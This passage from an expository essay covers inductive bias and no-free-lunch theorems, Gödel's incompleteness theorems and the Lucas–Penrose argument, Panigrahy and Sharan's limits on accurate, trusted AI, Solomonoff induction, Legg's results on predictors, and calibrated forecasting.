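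Goldblum and colleagues then tested whether a network's inductive bias suits only the field it was built for. They turned tables of data, on subjects such as flight delays and advertisement clicks, into small images with one pixel per column. An image network trained on these predicted well, although neighbouring pixels were unrelated. They attribute nearly all of this success to a general preference for simple rules, because an error bound based only on the trained network's simplicity came close to its actual error.

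Language models have a similar bias towards simplicity. The researchers generated number sequences from arithmetic formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i, and measured the probability GPT-3 assigned to each one. This probability fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula that generates the sequence, and the bias was stronger in larger versions of GPT-3. Even GPT-2 networks with random weights produced short repeating patterns far more often than chance, and training on text strengthened this bias.

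A learner that prefers simple rules doesn't need a small hypothesis class. Goldblum and colleagues combined a small image network, which did better on small datasets, with a large one, which did better on large datasets. They penalised the combined learner for relying on the large network, so it did this only when the data justified it. It did well on both kinds of dataset. Sterkenburg and Grünwald's requirement still holds, since a preference for simple rules is an inductive bias, but one such bias can serve many problems.

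Goldblum and colleagues go further and say the no-free-lunch theorems "should play no part" in discussions of inductive bias. That is fair for the theorem that averages evenly over all problems, but the worst-case theorem is a good explanation of why a learner needs a bias at all. Their datasets may also make the world look more regular than it is, because people tend to collect and publish data in which they expect to find a pattern. And a simple target isn't always easy for a network. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers fail on some simple problems with a recursive structure because they can do only limited computation on each input.

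### Guarantees relative to a model

Learning theory can prove some methods better than others, which seems to conflict with Wolpert's claim that no method has a formal justification without assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a hypothesis class, which they call a model. Least squares, for example, returns a line if the user supplies straight lines and a cubic curve if the user supplies cubics. The method is neutral between the two classes, and the user is responsible for the assumption.

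The theory's guarantee is relative to the chosen class, but it still justifies preferring cross-validation to anti-cross-validation. Suppose a user has two candidate rules for sorting spam, with error rates of 10% and 40%. Given enough held-back messages, cross-validation will almost certainly choose the better rule and anti-cross-validation the worse one.

Wolpert's theorem doesn't contradict this. In a world without patterns, both rules would misclassify about half of new messages. Cross-validation would still choose a rule nearly as good as the better of the two, but that rule would be about as accurate as guessing.

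On this view, the user needs only a reason to trust a particular model for a particular problem, not a proof that the world in general is suited to learning, which many philosophers since Hume have thought necessary. The guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the sample. Neither the method nor the theorem can provide that reason or show that the assumption holds.

### Learning a bias from other tasks

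A learner might get its model from experience with other tasks instead of from a user. An estate agent who has studied fifty towns may have found that prices rise smoothly with floor area in all of them. In the next town, the agent can rule out cubic curves that swing wildly and predict prices well from only four sales.

Learning a bias in this way can take relatively little data. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate learners and records of 2,000 past tasks. A programmer tries every learner on every task and keeps the one with the lowest average error on unseen cases. If new tasks come from the same source as the old ones, then with 99% confidence the chosen learner's average error on them will be at most 5.4 percentage points higher than on the old ones. Choosing a learner for a single task can also take relatively little data. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if someone chose among 100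 million models using 20,000 held-back examples, the chosen model's error on new cases would very probably be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on those examples.

But the papaya proof applies again. Suppose a visitor has been to a hundred islands, each with its own three kinds of papaya, and on every island kinds 1 and 3 have been either both tasty or both not. On the next island, the visitor likes kind 1 and predicts that kind 3 will be tasty. We can treat all 101 islands as one large problem with 303 cases, in which kind 3 on the last island is still unseen, and pair each possible history with the one that differs only in that case. The visitor has the same evidence in both histories and is right in exactly one, so the hundred islands don't improve the visitor's average accuracy when all histories are weighted equally.

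The visitor has replaced an assumption about papayas with an assumption that the next island resembles the others. The new assumption is usefully weaker because it doesn't specify which kinds match, so it would have worked just as well if kinds 2 and 3 had matched instead. Giraud-Carrier and Provost argued in 2005 that machine learning relies on an assumption of this sort, that the process that presents learners with problems does not make all problems equally likely.

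Wolpert defended the even average in the same way. He answered the objection that real targets aren't all equally likely by saying that as many uneven weightings favour one learner as favour its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this reply treats all the weightings as equally likely, an assumption Wolpert would have to justify.

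## Consistency and completeness in formal systems

A learner has to guess about cases it hasn't seen, so it needs assumptions. A mathematical proof also starts from assumptions, called axioms, though it involves no guessing. Gödel's incompleteness theorems, published in 1931, limit what anyone can derive from a fixed set of axioms.

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, stated so exactly that a program can check whether a list of formulas is a proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic. Its axioms describe zero, the step from each whole number to the next, addition, multiplication and induction. (Induction is the principle that something is true of every number if it is true of zero and always carries over from one number to the next.)

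The first theorem, in the stronger form that J. Barkley Rosser proved in 1936, is that no formal system has all four of these properties:

1. It is logically consistent, so it never proves both a statement and its negation.
2. It is logically complete, so it proves or refutes every statement in its language.
3. It is effectively axiomatised, so a program can list its axioms.
4. It is strong enough for basic arithmetic.

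According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, a system needs only seven simple axioms about zero, successor (the next number), addition and multiplication to meet the fourth condition, even without induction. The theorem also covers any system that can translate those axioms into its own language, as set theory can.

### A proof from the halting problem

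Gödel's proof turns formulas into numbers so that arithmetic can describe them. Aaronson's *PHYS771 Lecture 3* gives a shorter proof based on computer programs. It starts from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever finish. Running the program doesn't settle this, because a program that is still going after a million years might stop the next day.

A solution to the halting problem would answer many famous questions. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, states that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. A simple program can test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and halt only if it finds an exception. The conjecture is true if and only if this program never halts.

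Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program solves the halting problem. Suppose that some program P did. A programmer could then turn P into a program P′ that takes the code of any program Q. P′ runs forever if Q would halt when given its own code, and halts if Q would run forever. If P′ were given its own code, it would halt exactly when it runs forever. This is impossible, so P can't exist.

Suppose that a formal system has all four properties and also proves only true statements. "This program halts" can be expressed as a statement about whole numbers, because a number can encode the record of a program's run. *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorem via Undecidability of the Halting Problem* shows how to write such a statement using only addition, multiplication, comparison and the usual logical symbols. A search through the system's proofs could then determine whether any given program halts,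 by checking each proof until one shows that the program halts or that it doesn't. Because the system is complete, the search would always end. It would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such system exists.

This argument assumes that everything the system proves is true, which is a stronger condition than consistency. Aaronson's *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines* shows that consistency is enough by replacing the halting problem with an easier task. The solver is given a program that answers yes or no if it finishes, and must give the same answer as the program. If the program never finishes, the solver must still answer yes or no, but either is acceptable.

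No program can do even this. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a second program that takes any program's code, predicts how that program would answer when given its own code, and gives the opposite answer. Given its own code, the second program would have to finish with the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible.

Yet a system with all four properties would make the task possible. A computer could search for a proof or a disproof of "this program answers yes". The search is possible because a computer can list the axioms, and it ends because the system is complete. If the program being tested finishes, a system with basic arithmetic can prove its answer by following the run step by step, and a consistent system can't also prove the opposite. Therefore, no system can have all four properties.

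### The second theorem

The second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent, effectively axiomatised system with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. (The standard proofs need slightly more arithmetic than the first theorem does.)

Let F be such a system. Let D be a program that goes through all the proofs in F and halts if it finds a proof that D never halts. A standard programming technique gives D access to its own code.

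If D halted, F would prove that D never halts. But F could also prove that D halts, because a proof can trace D's finite run step by step, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, D never halts and F can't prove this. The statement "D never halts" is a version of the Gödel sentence of F.

F can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if F is consistent, then D never halts". If F also proved that F is consistent, it would prove that D never halts. D would then find that proof and halt, and F would be inconsistent.

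A consistent system can prove false statements. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then adding the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" keeps it consistent, because Peano arithmetic cannot prove that the axiom is false. Aaronson calls the resulting system a self-hating theory. It proves that some number encodes a proof of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, but for each number anyone can write down, it also proves that the number does not encode one.

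### Giving up one property

A system can have any of the four properties if it lacks another. The table assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe.

| System | Consistent | Complete | A program can list its axioms | Basic arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peano arithmetic | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Presburger arithmetic | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tarski's theory of the real numbers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
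| All true statements of arithmetic | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| An inconsistent extension of Peano arithmetic | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Presburger arithmetic, which dates from 1929, describes whole numbers with addition but without multiplication. It can prove that every number is either even or odd, since an even number is some number added to itself, but it can't state that there are infinitely many primes. A program can decide whether any statement in its language is true, but Fischer and Rabin proved in 1974 that the number of steps this takes must, in the worst case, grow doubly exponentially with the length of the statement.

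Short accounts of Gödel's theorem often leave out the condition that the formal system must be strong enough. Wolchover (2026) writes in *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* that no formal system of mathematics can ever be complete, but Presburger arithmetic is a complete formal system.

Alfred Tarski showed in 1948 that the elementary theory of the real numbers is complete, even though it has both addition and multiplication. This is possible because the theory's language has no way to single out the whole numbers among the reals. The equation x² + y² = 3, for example, has infinitely many real solutions but no whole-number ones. Tarski's theory can settle any such question about real solutions but can't express the question about whole-number solutions.

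In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed earlier work by Davis, Putnam and Robinson by proving that no general method can decide whether a polynomial equation has an integer solution. As a result, for every effectively axiomatised system that includes basic arithmetic and proves only true statements, some polynomial equation has no integer solution, but the system can't prove that it has none.

Someone might instead adopt every true statement about the whole numbers as an axiom. The resulting system is consistent and complete, but no program can list its axioms, because such a program could be used to solve the halting problem. Proofs in this system would be of little use, because no mechanical procedure could check that their starting points were axioms.

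An inconsistent system is complete because it proves every statement in its language, including 0 = 1. Suppose it proves both A and not-A, and let B be any statement. "A or B" follows from A, and B follows from "A or B" and not-A.

In practice, mathematicians give up completeness, and so far this has caused them few problems. The usual axioms of set theory (ZFC) are more than enough for all ordinary mathematics. But weaker systems can neither prove nor refute some natural statements. One of these statements concerns the following procedure. We write a number as a sum of powers of 2, and write the exponents the same way. We replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. Then we write the result in powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1 again, and so on.

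Starting from 3, this gives 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it gives 4, 26, 41, 60 and keeps growing for so long that the number of steps needed to reach 0 has more than 120 million digits. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence eventually reaches 0. Kirby and Paris showed in 1982 that Peano arithmetic can't prove this theorem.

Goodstein's theorem is unprovable in one system but can be proved in others. Feferman (2006), in *Provenly Unprovable*, says the idea that Gödel proved absolute limits to what people can know is a popular misconception. Anyone can make an unprovable statement provable by adding it to the system as an axiom. *On the question of absolute undecidability* (2010) notes that Gödel was quick to say that his theorems gave no example of a statement that is undecidable under every justified set of axioms.

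### Adding axioms

Adding the axiom "F is consistent" fills the gap in a system F. The larger system proves that D never halts, which F couldn't prove. But a program can list the new axioms too, so the larger system has its own version of D and can't prove its own consistency. Adding a second consistency axiom leaves a third gap, and so on.

Even a system that contains all of these axioms at once is incomplete, because a program can list them. Logicians call this stage ω, for the first ordinal number after all the whole numbers. Adding the axiom that the stage-ω system is consistent gives stage ω + 1, and the process can continue from there.

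Turing studied such sequences in 1939. *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings* (2024) gives his main theorem, which covers statements that every whole number passes some test a program can run, such as Goldbach's conjecture. If such a statement is true, some version of stage ω + 1 proves it. The proof of the theorem depends on a trick, so the result is less of an escape from incompleteness than it sounds.

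Many different programs can list the axioms of stage ω. A program chosen to prove Goldbach's conjecture checks the first n even numbers before it adds the nth consistency axiom. If it ever finds an exception, it instead adds an axiom stating that the system it is listing is consistent. By the second theorem, a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.

If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the program never finds an exception and lists exactly the usual axioms. Stage ω + 1 then adds the axiom that the listed system is consistent. It follows that the program never finds an exception, and therefore that the conjecture is true.

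But if the conjecture is false, the listed system is inconsistent and the new axiom is false. So nobody can be sure the axiom is true without already being sure of the conjecture. For this reason, Turing called his theorem "of no value".

Feferman proved a more general result in 1962. Instead of consistency axioms, he added axioms stating that whenever F proves that a number has some property, the number really has it. Repeating this far enough proves every true statement of arithmetic. According to *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024), his proof, like Turing's, relies on unusual definitions of the axioms. Feferman also showed that some single sequences of extensions eventually prove every arithmetical truth, but no program can follow such a sequence. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) reports that Feferman himself stressed how little we can learn from these results about what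 we can know.

Recognising which new axioms are true, then, is harder than finding them. Checking for consistency isn't enough, since "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" can be consistently added to Peano arithmetic but is almost certainly false. Set theorists have other reasons for accepting new axioms. Many find it plausible that certain extremely large infinite sets exist, and axioms asserting this settle some questions that ZFC leaves open. ZFC also leaves open the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the sizes of infinite sets, and the Stanford Encyclopedia finds no indication either way. A more capable reasoner might judge such axioms better than people do, or assign them probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting them, but Gödel's theorems don't provide a method for doing either.

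### Chaitin's bound

In the early 1970s Gregory Chaitin proved a version of the first incompleteness theorem that uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. If the formal system F is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, it can't prove that any particular string has a complexity above a certain limit, which is roughly the length of a program that lists F's theorems.

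Suppose such a program takes 10,000 bits. With about 1,000 more bits, a programmer can make it search for a theorem of the form "string x has a complexity above 12,000 bits" and print the first x it finds. If F proved any such theorem, this 11,000-bit program would print x, so x would have a complexity of at most 11,000 bits. F could also prove this from the steps of the program's run, so F would be inconsistent.

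Yet almost every long string is this complex. Recording 20,000 coin tosses gives a string of 20,000 bits. There are 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, but fewer than 2¹²⁰⁰¹ programs of 12,000 bits or less. The string's complexity is therefore almost certainly above 12,000, but F can't prove it.

One could add this fact about the string to F as an axiom, and it would almost certainly be true, but it would hardly ever help to answer other questions. Suppose a statement followed from such an axiom for each of 2¹²⁰⁰¹ different strings. F can prove, by counting programs, that at least one of these strings has a complexity above 12,000, so the statement would follow from F without any new axiom.

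Chaitin's theorem limits only what a formal system can prove about complexity, although it is often summarised as the claim that axioms can't prove a theorem containing more information than they do. The length of a list of axioms is a poor measure of what they can prove. A short program can list the axioms of ZFC, whereas a list of a million coin tosses takes far more space and proves almost nothing of interest. The theorem's limit also rises with the size of the system. For an AI model with a trillion 16-bit parameters, it would be roughly 16 trillion bits, so it would hardly constrain the model in practice.

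### Lucas and Penrose on human minds

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that Gödel's theorem proves that minds are not machines. The physicist Roger Penrose made a similar argument in books of 1989 and 1994. Its main steps are:

1. Suppose that a mathematician is equivalent to a machine. Then there is a formal system F that proves exactly the arithmetical statements that the mathematician can prove.
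2. F is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F has a Gödel sentence that is true but that F can't prove.
4. The mathematician can see that this sentence is true.
5. The mathematician can therefore prove something that F can't, which contradicts the first step.

The third step is correct if the second is, but the fourth is flawed. Gödel's argument shows only that *if* F is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true, and F can prove this conditional too. To get further than F, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia traces this objection to Hilary Putnam in 1960 and reports a wide consensus that the argument fails.

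People are not very good at recognising consistent systems. In 1932 Alonzo Church, one of the leading logicians of the century, suggested to Gödel that the incompleteness theorems might not apply to a system that Church had designed. Kleene and Rosser later proved that Church's system was inconsistent.

People may find it even harder to judge the system that describes their own reasoning. That system could be far too complicated for anyone to write down. Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that he might well be a Turing machine (a mathematical model of a computer) without being able to find out which one.

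A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that F proves "if F proves A, then A is true" only for statements A that F already proves. So if a mathematician is a consistent machine, the claim "everything I can prove is true" may be correct, but the mathematician can't prove it. Mathematicians may feel certain that their own proofs are sound, but that feeling doesn't show that they aren't machines.

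Gödel concluded more carefully in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or some problems about equations of the kind Matiyasevich studied are absolutely unsolvable. If human mathematical reasoning is equivalent to some sound formal system, then there is an equation that has no integer solution but that people could never prove has none.

Gödel accepted that his theorems don't settle which alternative is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that he favoured the first, because he thought it would be irrational for human reason to pose questions it could never answer. The logician Roman Kossak, however, writes that Gödel believed both. Either way, his reasons for believing the mind surpasses machines went beyond mathematics.

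There may also be a middle position. In *Gödel’s incompleteness theorems, free will and mathematical thought*, Feferman criticises both Gödel's and Lucas's arguments and ends with a modified version of the view that mathematical thought is mechanical. He suggests that mathematicians follow open-ended principles, such as induction, that they can apply to new concepts as they adopt them. Their reasoning could then follow formal rules without being limited to one fixed list of theorems.

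Progress in AI bears on the related idea that intelligence depends on self-reference. Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, writes that Penrose shared this idea with Douglas Hofstadter, whose book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* was far more optimistic about thinking machines. Aaronson says that AI systems now outperform most people at most intellectual tasks that are well enough defined to judge. Nobody had to build self-reference into these systems, which learned to discuss themselves and Gödel's theorem the same way they learned to discuss everything else. He observes that the most famous uses of self-reference in logic and computer science prove that something is impossible.

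This is good evidence against the view that designers must build self-reference into an intelligent machine. It doesn't directly refute Penrose's argument, which is about everything a mathematician could ever prove, not performance on a finite set of tasks. Aaronson concedes that a follower of Hofstadter could argue that self-reference emerges in these systems during training, but he doubts that anyone who hadn't read Hofstadter's book would find this a useful way to think about them.

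### Accurate, trusted and human-level systems

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, use a Gödel-style argument to prove a more limited claim about AI. They consider systems that may answer a question or abstain by answering "don't know", and they define three properties:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a false answer. Abstaining doesn't count as false.
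- A group of people trust the system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system is human-level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Their theorem is that no system has all three.

The main example is a system A that takes a program and judges whether it halts on every input. In the simplest case, A always finishes and always gives the same answer for the same program. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program called Gödel_program, which runs A on Gödel_program's own code. If A answers that Gödel_program always halts, Gödel_program loops forever. Otherwise, it halts at once.

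If A answered "always halts", it would be wrong, so an accurate A can't give that answer. The program therefore halts, so "doesn't always halt" would be wrong too, and A has to answer "don't know". But someone who trusts A can conclude from this short argument that the program halts.

If A might run forever on some questions, Gödel_program might also run forever while waiting for an answer. The general proof avoids this by giving the program a finished record of one of A's runs to check. It also covers systems that answer partly at random. Such a system can't have any chance of giving the right answer, because a single record of a run that ended in that answer would cause a contradiction.

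Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning, and to checking whether a program ever enters a state defined as harmful. They also prove a version with a time limit. For any number of steps T, there is a program with a short proof that it doesn't halt within T steps, but an accurate system that runs for less than about T steps has to answer "don't know". With more time, the system could run the program for T steps and see whether it halts. More computation therefore solves any one of these problems, but there is always another with a larger T.

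The theorem depends heavily on its definitions, including its definition of trust. The human proves that if A is accurate, then the program halts, and nothing prevents A from proving the same conditional. The human reaches the unconditional answer by assuming that A is accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan allow this assumption to rest on testing alone, so the human's "provably correct solution" may depend on an unproved premise. If A is inaccurate and answers "always halts", the program loops forever and the human who trusted A is wrong.

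The definition of human-level is also very demanding, since a system that solved every practical problem and abstained only on Gödel_program would not meet it. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that their result is a worst-case one and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They speculate that problems that refer to the system itself may not be far-fetched once AI systems are used for everything.

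Another version of the theorem relaxes the definition of accuracy, so that A may make mistakes as long as it is calibrated. If A answers "halts" on a share p of its runs, the program's real probability of halting must be within 0.25 of p. Even then, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that halts with probability at least 0.99, but on which a calibrated system that always finishes must abstain every time. Neither version applies to a system that is neither accurate nor calibrated on such programs, and that system could still be reliable on everything else.

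Engineers could also train a new system, A′, to give the right answer about A's Gödel_program. Panigrahy and Sharan reply that A′ then has a Gödel_program of its own, just as adding a consistency axiom to F leaves a new statement that the extended system cannot prove.

Panigrahy and Sharan's argument has the same structure as that of Lucas and Penrose. In both, someone outside a system constructs a problem that refers to it, assumes that the system makes no mistakes, and draws a conclusion that the system itself can't reach. Lucas and Penrose need people to *know* that the system is consistent, and they claim that people can know this about any machine. Panigrahy and Sharan explicitly assume this knowledge, and they claim nothing about systems that people don't trust. This makes their result a valid theorem, but also a much weaker claim about human abilities.

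The outsider could also be a second AI system. If it assumed A was accurate, it could follow the same short argument, even if it were much less capable than A. People can also be in A's position. In a 1962 reply to Lucas, the philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, but anyone else can see that it is true and say so.

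## Predicting every pattern versus being computable

Panigrahy and Sharan's Gödel_program does the opposite of whatever a system predicts about it. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had been trying to design a formal method for learning from experience, and in 1963 Hilary Putnam used the same technique to argue that no such method could meet both of two reasonable conditions: that it eventually detect every pattern a program can produce, and that a program be able to carry it out.

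### Writing the opposite of every prediction

Consider a sequence of 0s and 1s that appears one bit at a time. A predictor is a learner that sees the bits so far and predicts the next one. For any computable predictor, the following procedure writes a sequence on which every prediction is wrong:

1. Run the predictor on the bits written so far (at the start there are none).
2. Write the opposite of its prediction.
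3. Go back to step 1.

A computable predictor always finishes, so the procedure never gets stuck and the sequence is computable too.

Suppose the predictor repeats the last bit it saw, and predicts 0 at the start. It predicts 0, so the procedure writes 1. It then predicts 1, so the procedure writes 0. The result is 101010…, a very simple pattern. A slightly better predictor repeats the bit from two places back and makes only one mistake on 101010…, but the procedure can also produce a sequence that this predictor always gets wrong.

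| Predictor (predicts 0 until it has enough bits) | Its opposite sequence |
|---|---|
| Repeats the last bit | 1010 1010 1010 1010… |
| Repeats the bit from two places back | 1100 1100 1100 1100… |
| Repeats the bit from four places back | 1111 0000 1111 0000… |

Each predictor in the table learns the sequences in the rows above it, but gets every bit of its own opposite sequence wrong.

*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a version for predictors that output probabilities. The procedure writes whichever bit the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The predictor's logarithmic loss is then at least one bit at every step, whereas a predictor that had the procedure built in would have a loss of zero.

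The worst-case no-free-lunch theorem also shows that every learner fails some task, but that task may have no pattern. Here the sequence comes from a program only a few lines longer than the predictor, so a predictor needs an inductive bias even if every sequence is computable.

### Solomonoff's mixture

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that learns every computable pattern but is not computable itself. It combines the predictions of all programs, giving more weight to those that are short and have predicted well so far.

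Suppose each program gives a probability for the next bit. A program K bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−K), and the programs are written so that these weights add up to at most one. After each bit appears, the predictor multiplies each program's weight by the probability the program gave that bit, then rescales the weights. Its prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

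The probability that this mixture gives to a whole sequence is at least 2^(−K) times the probability that any one K-bit program gives to it. Taking logarithms, we get

total loss of the mixture ≤ total loss of the program + K

with logarithmic loss measured in bits. For example, suppose a 20-bit program predicts 101010… perfectly. The mixture then loses at most 20 bits over the whole infinite sequence. It loses more than one bit whenever it gives the correct next bit a probability below one half, so this can happen at most 19 times.

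The target may also be partly random, like the tosses of a biased coin. Let p be the true probability that the next bit is 1, and q the probability that the mixture gives. If some K-bit program computes p at every step, then

expected total of (p − q)² over all steps ≤ K × ln 2 / 2 ≈ 0.35 K

This follows from the bound on logarithmic loss. In natural logarithms, the mixture's expected extra loss at each step is at least 2(p − q)², by Pinsker's inequality, and its total extra loss is at most K × ln 2.

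With K = 100, the expected total squared error is at most about 35, however long the sequence is. The mixture's probability is therefore wrong by 0.1 or more at most about 3,500 times on average. The shortest suitable program gives the best bound, so the mixture learns simple targets quickly and complex ones more slowly.

### Why no program can compute the mixture

No program can compute the mixture. If one could, Putnam's procedure would generate a computable sequence that the mixture kept failing to predict, which the bound rules out. The difficulty is in listing the programs to include, because some never produce a next probability and, due to the halting problem, no program can find and remove exactly those.

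Solomonoff and Leonid Levin therefore developed a version that keeps the faulty programs. In this version, a computer runs a series of random coin tosses as its program, and the probability of a string is the chance that the output begins with it. Running more programs for longer gives lower bounds that approach this probability. Because some programs stop printing, the probabilities that the next bit is 0 and that it is 1 may add up to less than one.

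A prediction is the ratio of two such probabilities, and the estimated ratio can rise or fall as the approximations of both increase. A computer's estimate converges to the right value, but nobody can tell in general how close it is.

Sterkenburg proves that even approximating the predictions from below is impossible. If it were possible, a program could search for a run of 1s after which the predictor gives another 1 a probability above one half. Such a run must exist, because a predictor that learns every computable pattern learns an endless string of 1s. The program writes that run, adds a 0, and then searches for the next run. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor keeps giving these 0s a probability below one half, so it never learns the sequence.

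A practical version has to stop calculating at some point. That makes it computable, so it has an opposite sequence and no longer learns every pattern. Two computable approximations may also never agree, even in the limit. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), Neth uses these problems to attack a common defence of the theory. Its defenders say that the choice of programming language doesn't matter because every version makes the same predictions in the limit, and that people can use a computable approximation.

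The choice of language matters because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. A translator can convert between them, so changing the language raises K by at most the length of the translator. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that this shifts the error bound only by a constant. But the constant can be enormous. Someone could design a language in which a particular sequence of a billion coin tosses has a one-bit program, and the mixture would then predict that sequence from the start.

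Sterkenburg points out that, with a suitable language and time limit, any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's mixture. Calling a predictor an approximation of the mixture is therefore no evidence that it works well. Mingard and colleagues compared neural networks to the mixture because both are strongly biased toward simple rules. Sterkenburg doubts that the comparison explains much, and Solomonoff's guarantee doesn't apply to neural networks.

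### What a stronger predictor gains

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) asks how much a computable predictor can learn if it can't learn everything. He assumes unlimited time, memory and data, and says a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. He uses Kolmogorov complexity to measure the complexity of both predictors and sequences.

A very simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. One that always predicts 0 will learn any sequence that ends in an endless run of 0s, even if it begins with a million coin tosses. But to learn *every* sequence with a complexity of up to n bits, a predictor must itself have a complexity of at least about n bits. The sequence in which every bit is the opposite of the predictor's guess is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor were much simpler than n bits, it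 would have to learn that sequence, but it gets every bit of it wrong.

A predictor of about that size is also enough. Let h be the number of programs of at most n bits that print forever. Legg's predictor contains h. To predict the next bit, it runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have printed up to that position. It then finds the first of these whose output matches the bits so far and predicts that program's next bit. Without h, it couldn't determine whether a program that had stopped printing would start again. Writing down h takes about n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) bits, which is 1,021 bits if n is 1,000. The rest of the predictor has a fixed length.

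Legg's two results together show that a predictor needs roughly 100 more bits of its own to guarantee that it learns every sequence up to a complexity 100 bits higher. These have to be the right bits, and no program can compute h for every n. Adding axioms to a formal system is similar, because someone has to supply information that the system can't generate.

Some single sequences require a predictor this complex. For any n, there is a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the one predicted by whichever predictor shorter than n bits has made the fewest mistakes so far. No predictor that short can learn this sequence, because if one stopped making mistakes, it would eventually have the best record, and its next prediction would be wrong. Legg concludes that predicting these sequences requires information that nobody could learn by watching them.

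Legg also proves that if a consistent formal system can express the claim that a predictor learns every sequence up to a given level of complexity, there is some level above which the system can't prove that claim for any predictor. Such a proof would show that the predictor is itself at least about that complex, and by Chaitin's theorem the system can't prove this above a certain limit. Legg estimates that the limit is on the order of 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of system and language.

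He infers that, beyond some point, researchers will have to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment. He says the same of systems that learn to act for rewards, because they have to predict which actions will bring rewards. But another of his results weakens this conclusion. A single short predictor learns every sequence whose first n bits take fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute for all large enough n. The difficulty therefore comes only from sequences that take far too long to compute in practice.

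That short predictor is also too slow to use. After seeing 50 bits, it runs every program of up to 50 bits for 2⁵¹ steps each, or about 5 × 10³⁰ steps. A computer that performs a billion billion steps a second would need around 160,000 years. For sequences that anyone could actually compute, the practical obstacle is the predictor's running time. Legg notes that reversing a bit takes almost no time, so every predictor also fails on some sequence that takes only slightly longer to compute than the predictor takes to run. Faster computers make it practical to run slower predictors, but those also fail on some sequences.

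### Calibrated forecasts

Random guesses don't help a predictor get the bits right. Legg points out that a program can estimate which bit the predictor is less likely to choose and output that one, so the predictor is right at most about half the time. But randomness can help a forecaster with a more modest goal.

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when the forecast is 70%, and likewise for every other forecast. Suppose an opponent controls the weather and can work out each forecast in advance. The opponent makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise. It then rains on every day with a forecast of 40%, for example. Every forecast the forecaster uses is at least 50 percentage points away from the actual frequency of rain on the days with that forecast.

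Oakes and Dawid published results of this kind in 1985. According to *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (2008), Oakes showed that every deterministic forecasting system is miscalibrated on some sequence. But Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who uses random numbers can be calibrated on every sequence.

The opponent now has to fix today's weather before seeing today's random number, though it may still know the forecaster's method and all past forecasts and weather. If the opponent could see the forecast first, its original strategy would work as well as before. The guarantee is also slightly weaker, since it holds with high probability and to within a small margin.

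A simpler method that Foster published later shows why this works. Suppose that, among the days with a forecast of 40%, it has rained on three more days than the forecasts implied, and among the days with a forecast of 50%, it has rained on three fewer. The forecaster then tosses a coin to choose between 40% and 50%.

| Today's weather | Coin picks 40% | Coin picks 50% | Average change in total discrepancy |
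|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Discrepancy grows by 0.6 | Discrepancy shrinks by 0.5 | +0.05 |
| Dry | Discrepancy shrinks by 0.4 | Discrepancy grows by 0.5 | +0.05 |

The average change is half the gap between the two forecasts, whatever the opponent does. With forecasts 1 percentage point apart, that is only 0.005 a day. A suitable pair nearly always exists, because it can't rain less often than a forecast of 0% implies or more often than a forecast of 100% implies. The full method uses a weighted coin when the two discrepancies differ.

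Calibration is much easier than accurate prediction. If rainy and dry days alternate, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but misses an obvious pattern. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) describes two readings of Foster and Vohra's result. On the pessimistic reading, a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass the same test as an expert, so the test is a poor way to recognise experts. On the optimistic reading, long-run frequencies are predictable even when an opponent controls them.

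Kakade and Foster found a different solution in 2004. They kept the forecaster deterministic but blurred the test, so that a forecast of 49.9% counts partly towards the record for forecasts just above 50%. The opponent's strategy fails under the blurred test because it depends on a sharp change at 50%.

### Probabilities for mathematical statements

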